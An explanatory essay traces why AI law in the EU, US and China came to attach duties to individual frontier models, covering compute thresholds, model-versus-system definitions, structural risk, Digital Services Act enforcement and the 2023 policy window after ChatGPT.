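# Why AI regulation came to target individual frontier models

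## What an AI law can regulate: models, systems, uses and companies

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the law on how companies build AI and how people use it. The European Commission's first proposal for an AI law, in 2021, sorted AI by how much risk it posed. Between 2022 and 2024, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States added a different kind of rule, which attaches duties to individual AI models, the trained networks inside products such as ChatGPT. These rules select models mainly by how much computation was used to train them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the EU's AI Act of 2024 and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, all used a computation threshold.

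Lawmakers could have targeted something other than individual frontier models. A law's regulatory target is the thing its duties attach to. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides the choice of target into four questions: what the law covers, whom it binds, where it applies and when. The law also needs an instrument, which is a legal tool applied to the person or company the law binds. Some instruments, such as licences and compulsory insurance, apply before any harm occurs, while others, such as fines and lawsuits, come after it.

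### From the chip to the loan applicant

Imagine a bank that uses a chatbot on its website to screen loan applicants. The chatbot asks about income and debts, then either forwards the application to a loan officer or rejects it. The bank bought the chatbot from a software vendor, which pays an AI developer for access to a large language model. The developer trained that model on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre.

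A government could regulate AI chips by restricting their export or by requiring the cloud companies that rent them out to check who their customers are. It would need to know where the chips are and who is using them, but it wouldn't need to understand particular uses of AI, such as lending. Training a leading model takes so many resources that regulators can tell which companies are scaling up by tracking those resources (Caputo 2025).

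The next stage is the training run, in which the developer adjusts the network's numerical parameters on an enormous quantity of data, usually over weeks or months. The law can require the developer to report the run or get a licence for it. The regulator needs one number, the training compute, which is the total count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The think tank Third Way compares it to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. Developers can estimate the number before the run begins, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, so a duty can apply before the model exists.

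Once a model exists, the regulator can require the developer to test it for dangerous capabilities, protect its parameters from theft, publish information about it or let outside auditors examine it. All of this depends on knowing what the model can do, which is much harder to establish than the number of operations used to train it. Capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training. Schuett and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to impose pre-training duties on systems with certain capabilities, because nobody knows before training which systems will have them.

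The vendor turns the model into a system by adding a chat window, standing instructions, filters and perhaps a database of the bank's lending rules. For systems in sensitive areas, the AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, among other things. To enforce such rules, a regulator has to know how the finished product behaves at its particular job, for example whether it turns away more applicants from one district than from another where people earn the same.

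A law can also regulate the bank, which the AI Act calls the deployer. It can make the bank assess the chatbot's effects, keep a member of staff in charge of refusals, or tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the last duty still applied from August 2026, although the EU had postponed its stricter rules. The regulator has to find out what happens inside the bank, particularly whether the loan officer ever overrules the chatbot.

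A rule can also apply to a use of AI, regardless of who carries it out or what software they use. The AI Act, for example, lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the uses whose rules the EU postponed in July 2026, and Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027. Rules of this kind cover only the uses that their writers thought of in advance.

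The law places no duty on the applicant, who is at the end of the chain, but it can give her rights, such as the protection against purely automated decisions in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, or a claim for damages. She then has to find out for herself that software rejected her application, and whether the fault lay in the bank's lending policy, the vendor's instructions or the developer's model.

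Far fewer companies build the most advanced AI systems than might use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American firms building these systems at five to ten, while thousands of banks, landlords and employers might use them. But the harm happens where the systems are used, and an official who monitors only chips and training runs will not see a bank use one to refuse a loan.

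### What triggers a law and what it then requires

A law's trigger, the fact that brings someone under the law, can differ from what its duties cover.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example in which the two come apart. A statute could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and could then require that developer to vet its staff for saboteurs, guard its secret algorithms and keep its internal safety procedures in force. The trigger is a model. The duties concern the company's conduct, and some of them have nothing to do with any particular model. The reverse is possible too: a law could cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and require each to publish a document on how its models should behave. (Their argument that the trigger itself should be a feature of the company belongs to the period after California's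 veto.)

The drafters of a statute may have included a compute threshold because it is a convenient way to find the right companies, even if they did not think the danger lies in the model itself. Schuett and colleagues treat the threshold as a first filter. In their approach, developers above it must assess their models' risks and may face further duties depending on the results.

One statute can also contain several triggers. The AI Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarizes it. The loan chatbot can fall under both sets of rules, with the vendor and the bank responsible for the system and the developer responsible for the model.

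### Why one model serves thousands of uses

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. They can give it written instructions or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. The expensive training from scratch happens once. A vendor can then turn the same model into a loan screener, a tutor or a programming assistant for a small fraction of the original cost.

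AI models used to be tied to particular tasks. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how researchers and officials have defined these terms, and the definitions it found from 2016 to 2020 described models this way. A rule about credit scoring therefore reached both the people who had built a credit-scoring model and those who ran it, and they all knew what the model was for.

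The developer of a foundation model may never learn that a bank is using it for loans. The bank and the vendor know about the loans but did not train the model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users will generally have little ability to detect dangerous properties introduced by training. Lawmakers also have to predict what people will do with a tool that can do almost anything with text. They will miss some uses if they list them narrowly, and may cover far too much if they write the law broadly.

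A Texas bill, HB 1709, shows the second problem. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI made a decision that materially affected a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critics of the bill, read "decision" as covering every small step toward the final one. On this reading, a small firm might have had to complete an assessment for advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. They allow that a court might have rejected this reading, and that impact assessments could be reasonable for a bank that lets AI decide on loan applications. Lending is an easy case for a rule about uses, but the many other things the same model does in the same bank are harder cases.

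"General-purpose AI model" is a legal category in the AI Act, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) treats it as largely the same thing as a foundation model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, so the models that qualify change over time, and each law has to set a threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, and lets the Commission add models below that threshold. The American executive order set a provisional threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and used no other test for general-purpose models. The Institute for Law & AI describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

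### Where the model ends

"AI model" has no single agreed definition. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". They trace many of the official definitions to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In 2019 the OECD's experts described a model as a representation of the world outside the system, but by 2024 the OECD also used the word for almost any component that turns inputs into outputs.

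Sun and colleagues propose defining a model narrowly, as trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world and whatever connects the parts. The vendor's standing instructions and the database of lending rules therefore belong to the system. If the vendor attaches a small set of extra trained parameters to make the model better at banking, those belong to the model. Safety filters are harder to classify, and Sun and colleagues first allow that a filter with trained parameters may be part of the model but later place filters with the system.

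In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the model could generate such text anyway, but the court looked at what they had added, including changes to the instructions and safety settings, and held them responsible. A problem with a service can also originate in the model. When Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, it acted against the service, but part of its complaint concerned personal data that OpenAI had used in training. Putting new notices on a website does not remove that data from the model's parameters. OpenAI ran both the service and the model, so the authority had to deal with only one company, whereas the bank's case would involve three.

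Fine-tuning raises the question of when a modified model counts as a new one and whoever modified it becomes responsible as its developer. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original. SB 1047 set its threshold at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost of at least $10 million. Sun and colleagues doubt that compute is the right measure, because light fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while heavy retraining may change its behaviour less. A vendor could undo much of the original developer's safety work and stay far below either threshold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sets out one response, which is to require the original developer to vet customers who want to modify its model, monitor them and cut them off if necessary.

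Combining models makes these categories even harder to separate. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are any safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Adding tools has a similar effect. If the vendor lets the chatbot fetch credit files and send refusal letters by itself, the chatbot becomes what the industry calls an agent. It can then do more to an applicant, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. According to Nannini and colleagues, when an agent runs on another company's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately, each with its own duties. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the agent's tools count as part of the system.

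OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has used the term "system card" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7.

### Four explanations for the choice

There are four main explanations for why lawmakers chose to target individual frontier models even though such models are hard to delimit, and more than one may be right.

One possible explanation is legibility, meaning how easily a state can identify, count and compare the things it wants to govern. Training compute is a number that developers know early. If legibility drove the choice, we would expect drafters to keep the compute threshold even while admitting that it measures danger badly, and to look for another countable trigger once compute stopped tracking capability. But chips and company budgets are countable too. If drafters knew they could use those and chose the model anyway, legibility explains why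 they put a number in the law but not why they applied it to models.

Another explanation is that the developers cooperated. They were already testing their models, and several had made public safety commitments before any statute required it. This explanation is more likely if the legal duties copy those commitments, especially if lawmakers dropped the duties that companies fought. It is less likely if lawmakers had chosen to regulate models before the companies offered anything, or passed model rules over their objections.

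ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may have opened a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Draft laws that had no rules for models before the release but gained them soon after would be good evidence for this. Serious legislative work on models before November 2022 would count against it, as would new model laws passed long after the excitement had faded. Even if the evidence is strong, a policy window explains when lawmakers acted better than why they targeted models, since someone still had to have a proposal about models ready.

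The last possible explanation is that lawmakers turned to models because the harms that model rules leave out often have no one to hold responsible. Suppose most lenders automate their screening and close the branches where an applicant could once argue her case, and people with irregular work slowly lose access to credit. Every lender has acted lawfully, so it is unclear whom the state should fine, or for what. Researchers were writing about such harms before ChatGPT existed, some of them using the term "structural risk". If this explanation is right, there should be evidence that lawmakers or their advisers raised these harms, looked for a party to regulate and a tool to regulate it with, and gave up. Evidence that they ignored a workable tool they already had would count against it. If nobody raised these harms at all, the record would be harder to interpret, because lawmakers cannot reject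 an option they never considered.

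## 2019 to 2022: harms spread across society and the search for someone to answer for them

In early 2019, people who wrote about the dangers of AI mostly sorted them into misuse, such as faking a video to disrupt an election, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this division misses harms that can occur without either. They asked policymakers to also consider structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives and the environment in which they act.

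### Harm without a culprit

People who see AI harm as misuse look for a malicious person whose motives or access the state could change, while those who see it as an accident look for an engineer who could have been more careful or competent. Both groups assume that harm would become much less likely if one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from situations in which changing one agent's behavior would make almost no difference. They compare these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

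Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railways before the First World War. Armies mobilised by train, and because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn a crisis in which most governments thought they were defending themselves into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. But the trains ran as designed, nobody misused them, and a more cautious general would have faced the same timetables. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helped states find each other's hidden missiles, a government that feared losing its own might strike first, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Their other examples, including monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy,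 are closer to the usual subjects of domestic law.

They also discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. Better software would not have removed the pressure on those engineers, who worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

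The Uber crash illustrates the problem of legal responsibility less well than the railways do, because Uber owned the car, employed the engineers and could have left the brake on. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so the same crash can involve both bad incentives and bad decisions. One reader objected to describing the crash simply as an accident, because the engineers had probably realised that the car would be less safe. A safety rule or a negligence claim can reach a single company that responds to bad incentives, but it is much harder to find an addressee, the person or organisation on whom a legal duty falls, when thousands of companies respond to the same incentives at once.

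Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the law could address such harms. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change everyone's incentives through regulation and liability, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought regulators' lack of resources and competence was the biggest obstacle in practice. No higher authority can do this between countries, so a collective norm needs a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violators credibly. One of their precedents is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Those chemicals could be listed by name, relatively few companies made them, and scientists could measure them in the air. Few of the social harms attributed to AI are so easy to define or measure.

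### Who could sue over lost trust in the news?

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, examined the same difficulty as a problem of European law. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes three harms that a single AI system can cause. If the police use face recognition software that misidentifies people of colour more often than others, a man they wrongly stop suffers individual harm. The people of colour harmed in this way suffer collective harm, which is the sum of their individual harms. Smuha argues that the software also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people the cameras never film, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

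EU law mostly relied on individuals to challenge such practices, and Smuha gives three reasons why they often won't. They may not know that an AI system has harmed them, or be able to prove it (what she calls the knowledge gap problem). They may know, but find the harm too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the threshold problem). Or they may have consented to the practice in exchange for a service they like, without caring about its effects on other people (the egocentrism problem). Consent is a particularly poor safeguard against such effects because the people affected indirectly never gave it.

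Declining trust in news shows how these problems combine. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes one way it could happen: language models make misinformation cheaper to produce, more people produce it, and readers find it harder to trust anything online, so a society struggles to respond together to a crisis. In a hypothetical country where this goes on for five years, a few websites publish deliberate lies, while hundreds of others save money on reporters by publishing machine-written articles that are mostly accurate. Social media platforms recommend whatever people click on. By the end, readers doubt accurate reports too, and many residents of a town ignore an official warning that their water is contaminated.

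A resident who wants to sue must first show that she has standing, the right to bring a case, which usually requires an injury of her own. She complains that people around her no longer believe true warnings, but everyone else in the town could say the same. If a fake article had tricked her out of €50, she would have an injury, but the case would cover only that loss, not the town's loss of trust. She probably can't tell which articles a machine wrote, and she agreed to the platform's terms because she enjoys her feed.

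She then has to prove causation. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Here it would have, because trust would have fallen about as far without any one website, which is the situation Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. Trust in the news may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the closure of local papers. Smuha adds that societal harm often appears long after the conduct that contributed to it, and usually comes from many repeated acts that each do little damage.

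Choosing a defendant is no easier. The developer's model generated the text, but it also generated millions of harmless documents, and the websites could have switched to a rival. The websites mostly published lawful articles. The platforms wrote nothing, and the advertisers who paid for it all may never have seen the pages. Lawyers call this the problem of many hands. Smuha finds it among the components of a single AI system, among the people inside an organisation that uses one, and across networks of such organisations. Even if the resident won, it is unclear what a court could order, since much of the conduct was legal and the law protects much of the speech.

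Existing law can still deal with parts of the problem. A politician can sue over a defamatory article, and the police can pursue a fraudster. But those cases concern particular victims, and winning all of them would not necessarily restore readers' trust in accurate reports.

### What environmental law could lend

Someone who lives downstream from forty factories has much the same problem as the resident, but under environmental law she does not have to solve it alone. Smuha drew three mechanisms from that law.

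The first is public oversight. Authorities enforce standards, and a project likely to have significant effects on the environment needs an impact assessment before approval, with a chance for the public to comment. The second is public monitoring. An EU agency gathers and publishes independent information on the state of the environment. The third is a set of procedural rights from the Aarhus Convention, an international agreement. Members of the public can ask authorities for environmental information, comment on decisions, and challenge unlawful decisions in court, all without showing that they suffered harm themselves.

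Applied to AI, this would require a welfare office considering software to help decide claims to first publish an assessment of its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, on which anyone could comment. The office would then have to evaluate the software regularly and open it to independent audits, while a public agency tracked such systems' effects on society over time. A citizen could challenge the office in court for skipping the assessment, even if she had never claimed benefits. Smuha also wanted lawmakers to explore similar rights against private services that had become part of the public sphere, such as social media platforms.

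The comparison with pollution is weakest in measurement, because an inspector can't sample the rule of law the way they can test a river for nitrates. Smuha recognised this and suggested breaking such interests into measurable parts, as the World Justice Project does in its rule of law index. An index of this kind could show that the rule of law in a country was getting worse, but not which company or use of AI was responsible. A regulator would need some idea of that before it could set a limit for anyone.

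Of these mechanisms, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law included only part of the first. Smuha credits it with moving the burden of enforcement from individuals to public authorities. But its ban on manipulative AI required physical or psychological harm to a person, so it would not have covered manipulation that damaged an election without injuring anyone. The proposal assessed high-risk systems one at a time, which left out the cumulative effect of many similar systems. The Commission could add uses to the high-risk list because of dangers to health, safety or fundamental rights, but not because of dangers to society's broader interests. The proposal gave citizens no right to complain to the supervisory authorities.

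### The Digital Services Act chooses the platform

In December 2020, four months before the AI proposal, the Commission had proposed a law that did address some of these harms, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The EU adopted it in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The DSA's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, a term later borrowed for the AI Act. The risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on civic discourse and elections. The companies must then take reasonable measures to reduce these risks and pay for an independent audit, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

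This design avoids most of the problems that would defeat the resident's lawsuit. The Commission brings the case, so no individual needs standing. It does not have to prove that a platform changed an election result, because a company breaks the law by assessing its risks carelessly or doing too little about them. The law applies to platforms, which sit between the many people who publish and their readers, and a platform can change what it recommends without knowing which website or AI model produced the text. The trigger is also easy to count, so a state that wanted a countable threshold did not have to choose training compute.

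The Commission has used these powers, though slowly at first. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included misleading users with its paid blue checkmark and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Alaphilippe (2026) describes the decision as the end of a two-year process. The decision concerned transparency duties, not the assessment of risks to society.

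In May 2026, the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act over a risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own service, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission considered this a particularly serious breach because so much of the act depends on honest assessments, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). In July, the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. This was the third fine under the act and the largest so far, according to Jahangir (2026).

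Both marketplace fines concern goods. An inspector can order a phone charger, test it and show that it is illegal, then ask why the company's assessment overlooked it. The remedy can also be fairly specific. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), under the plan the Commission accepted in October 2026, Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform, check whether its recommendations spread illegal goods, and use reliable metrics to see whether its measures work. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, so it is too early to know whether shoppers will find fewer illegal products.

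The main election case has made much less progress. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Romanian authorities sent the Commission classified documents about disinformation campaigns on TikTok. The constitutional court annulled the result in December. On 17 December the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok, partly to find out whether it had done enough about risks specific to a country's language and region (The Diplomat Bucharest, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation had no deadline.

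Investigators had more to work with in Romania than they would in most cases of lost public trust, because they had a particular election, a particular platform and intelligence reports. TikTok disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts that had tried to promote Georgescu and a political party through mass comments, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). In an experiment by the campaign group Global Witness, TikTok's feed strongly favoured Georgescu over his rival Elena Lasconi. But DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* cautions that nobody knows how much of this came from malicious actors and how much from what ordinary users chose to watch. It also asks where the Commission can legally draw the line between a platform that handled the risk diligently and one that didn't.

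Almost two years later, the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in October 2026 that more evidence might come from other European elections, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Dan Barna, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, had complained in January that the damage was done and that Europe needed rapid responses, not findings after the event. Romania's court had acted within weeks, but it cancelled the vote, which did not change how TikTok recommends videos.

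In two other cases the Commission has challenged the recommendations themselves. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported a preliminary finding in February 2026 that features such as infinite scrolling could put TikTok's users on "autopilot". In November the Commission told TikTok to change a feed that it said could expose children and vulnerable people to harmful content (*EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, Euronews, 2026). TikTok rejects both findings. These cases are closer to societal harm than the marketplace cases because they concern the design of a service that millions of people use, but the Commission's argument still depends mainly on harm to the users themselves.

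A preliminary finding against Meta shows how little annual risk assessments and audits can achieve. In December 2026 the European Commission accused the company of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. The act's independent audits, which platforms first published in late 2024, covered much of the same period. Meta can still contest the finding, but if it holds up, the company went through several rounds of assessment and auditing while a harm it had itself identified continued.

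### China's register of algorithms

China's government also made the company that runs a service responsible, but chose a different trigger. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, single out services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning services that could sway what people think or bring them together to act. Within ten working days of launching such a service, the provider must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submit details including the type of algorithm and the provider's own assessment of it. Officials have more freedom to decide whom this description covers than they would with a threshold based on the number of users.

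Under the Chinese rules, the state also defines the problem, which is the first item on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's list. Providers must uphold "mainstream values" and spread what the rules call positive energy. A European regulator can't define healthy public debate in that way. Regnier stressed that the Commission was only trying to make sure that an election's result reflected the voters' choice, not to decide who should win.

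China's regulator published its first list of registered algorithms in August 2022. It had 30 entries, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. A year later, the country's interim measures on generative AI extended registration to chatbots and similar services that are open to the public and could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered with the national regulator. Under a technical standard from the same year, developers must ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The duty falls on the service provider, who has to test the model to meet it.

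The algorithm rules cap fines at 100,000 yuan, or roughly $14,000, which is trivial for a large technology company. The regulator can also decide whether a service may operate, which matters far more, and it runs enforcement campaigns, including one from November 2024 to February 2025 against echo chambers, manipulated rankings and unfair algorithmic pricing. The register shows that a state can find and list the services that shape opinion, but it is much less clear whether registration has reduced manipulation or made people trust what they read. The published entries contain only short descriptions, and in a country that censors its media, an absence of public complaints would be poor evidence of trust.

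### Law, evidence and political will

Both laws show that someone can be made responsible for harms spread across society, at least when those harms pass through a few large online services. European lawmakers also did not have to wait for a new legal power. Smuha recounts that the EU adopted its first environmental measures before its treaties mentioned environmental policy. The EU relied on its general power over the internal market, arguing that differing national standards obstructed trade, and it later based the DSA on the same power.

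American lawmakers face a more serious legal obstacle, because the First Amendment limits what the government can demand of companies that publish speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as disinformation, finding that the law likely compelled speech unconstitutionally. An American copy of the DSA's duties on civic discourse would probably meet the same objection. The First Amendment doesn't explain why there are no rules on harms that have little to do with speech, such as the gradual loss of access to credit.

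Missing evidence explains more of the European record. The Commission has the same powers over TikTok and Temu, yet it has fined Temu and is still collecting documents about TikTok and the Romanian election. Research on structural risk has not supplied this evidence. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) describes how AI could destabilise trust and shift power, and proposes studying these effects through scenarios, simulations and foresight. A government may learn of a danger from these methods, but they are unlikely to convince a court that a particular company should pay a fine. Better monitoring of the kind Smuha proposed would have helped, but the AI proposal of 2021 did not provide for it.

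That omission was a political choice. The Commission may have thought that the DSA would take care of manipulation and elections, leaving the AI law to deal with products and individual rights. But many AI systems are not used on social media platforms. If every bank in a region automates its lending and people with irregular work lose access to credit, the DSA does not apply. Financial supervisors were again an obvious authority to involve, since the 2021 proposal put them in charge of enforcing its rules on banks and they could have collected refusal rates from all of them. The proposal required them to check whether each bank's system met the requirements, but not to find out how all the systems together affected borrowers.

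## November 2022 to September 2023: ChatGPT puts AI on legislators' agendas

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. More than a million people tried it within days, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Busch's comparison of AI policy in Germany and the UK, *Between Regulation and Promotion*, treats the release as a drastic turning point. In May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about rules for AI. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that "a year ago we couldn't have had this hearing" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

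### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon proposed a theory of why governments take up an issue at one time and ignore it at another. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as three separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, issues compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, people inside and outside government work on ideas and solutions, often for years and sometimes before anyone in power wants them. The political stream includes the national mood, elections and the strength of interest groups.

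Occasionally a policy window opens and someone can join the three streams of problems, policies and politics. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They invest time, energy and money in a solution they already favour, and when a suitable problem appears, they persuade politicians that their solution fits it.

Kingdon's theory was about agenda-setting, or how an issue comes up for serious consideration, and other researchers later extended it to the decisions that follow. The distinction matters here because Congress discussed AI a great deal in 2023 but passed almost no legislation on it. The theory is also easy to apply loosely. DeLeo and colleagues cite critics who complain that researchers share Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing definitions, and almost any new law can be explained after the fact as the product of a policy window.

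AI was already on some agendas before ChatGPT. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* applies Kingdon's framework to 63 strategy documents that the US government collected between 2016 and 2020. Legislators had also passed a few rules on particular uses of AI, mostly after scandals involving such uses. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits high-profile cases of discrimination, opacity and surveillance with driving policy in those years. Its examples include a law on AI in job interviews and a Californian law that requires bots to identify themselves.

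Millions of people used ChatGPT directly, with no bank or employer in between, and many of them did not distinguish the product from the general-purpose model behind it. That may have made it easier to think of the model as the thing to regulate, but it did not make that view inevitable. The Italian authority that restricted ChatGPT in 2023 treated it as a service that had broken data protection law.

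### A line drawn at GPT-4

In February 2023 the front page of the New York Times carried a columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. Anna Lenhart, who then advised House members on technology, had seen journalism catch lawmakers' attention before, but wrote in *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* (2024) that "this was different". OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March.

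Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, and its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

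The letter set its limit at GPT-4, but nobody could measure whether a new system exceeded it. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute wrote that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The institute added that this would affect only "a very small pool of actors". OpenAI had already suggested, in a statement quoted in the letter, that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models.

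Within four months of ChatGPT's release, and before Congress had held its main hearing on AI, campaigners had proposed a compute threshold for the most powerful models. The letter also asked for longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing hardware, audits, liability for harm, and institutions to cope with the disruption AI would cause to the economy and democracy.

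The letter's main demand fits only some of the harms it describes, which include machine-generated propaganda, the automation of all jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. A pause on larger models might well reduce the last danger, but it would do little about the first two, because companies could keep selling GPT-4 and weaker models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose 2021 paper on large language models is the first source the letter cites, objected at the end of March that the letter had the wrong target. They argued that the harms came from what people and companies were already doing with automated systems, and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative working conditions. The institute replied to such critics that it also took present harms seriously and had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against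 them.

On 30 May a second statement brought in the heads of the leading companies. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another celebrated AI researcher. Its single sentence began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and went on to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many politicians had thought of this danger as science fiction. The statement proposed no law, but it contributed to the problem stream by making the danger respectable enough to discuss.

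### Altman asks for a licence

Congress took up the subject in earnest two weeks before that statement. The Senate held two AI hearings on 16 May, and the House held another the next day (American Action Forum's *AI Trending in Congress*). Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee questioning Altman, opened its hearing with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read by a software clone of his voice, made from his speeches.

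Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had an obligation to do better with AI before the threats became real. The Brennan Center notes that Congress had passed neither a data privacy law nor new rules for platforms, despite prominent hearings in 2018 on election interference and data harvesting. Hawley shared Blumenthal's worry, so the issue had support from both parties. But Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, pointed out that the Senate had been created to slow things down.

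Most of the harms Blumenthal listed depend on how people use AI: disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation and fraud. His "biggest nightmare" was huge job losses. The witnesses then proposed two different targets for regulation.

Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". Asked later for specific reforms, he said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke these licences. He told the senators that training compute would be the easiest way to set the threshold, but that he preferred to define it by what a model could do. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* reported that he wanted oversight to fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own.

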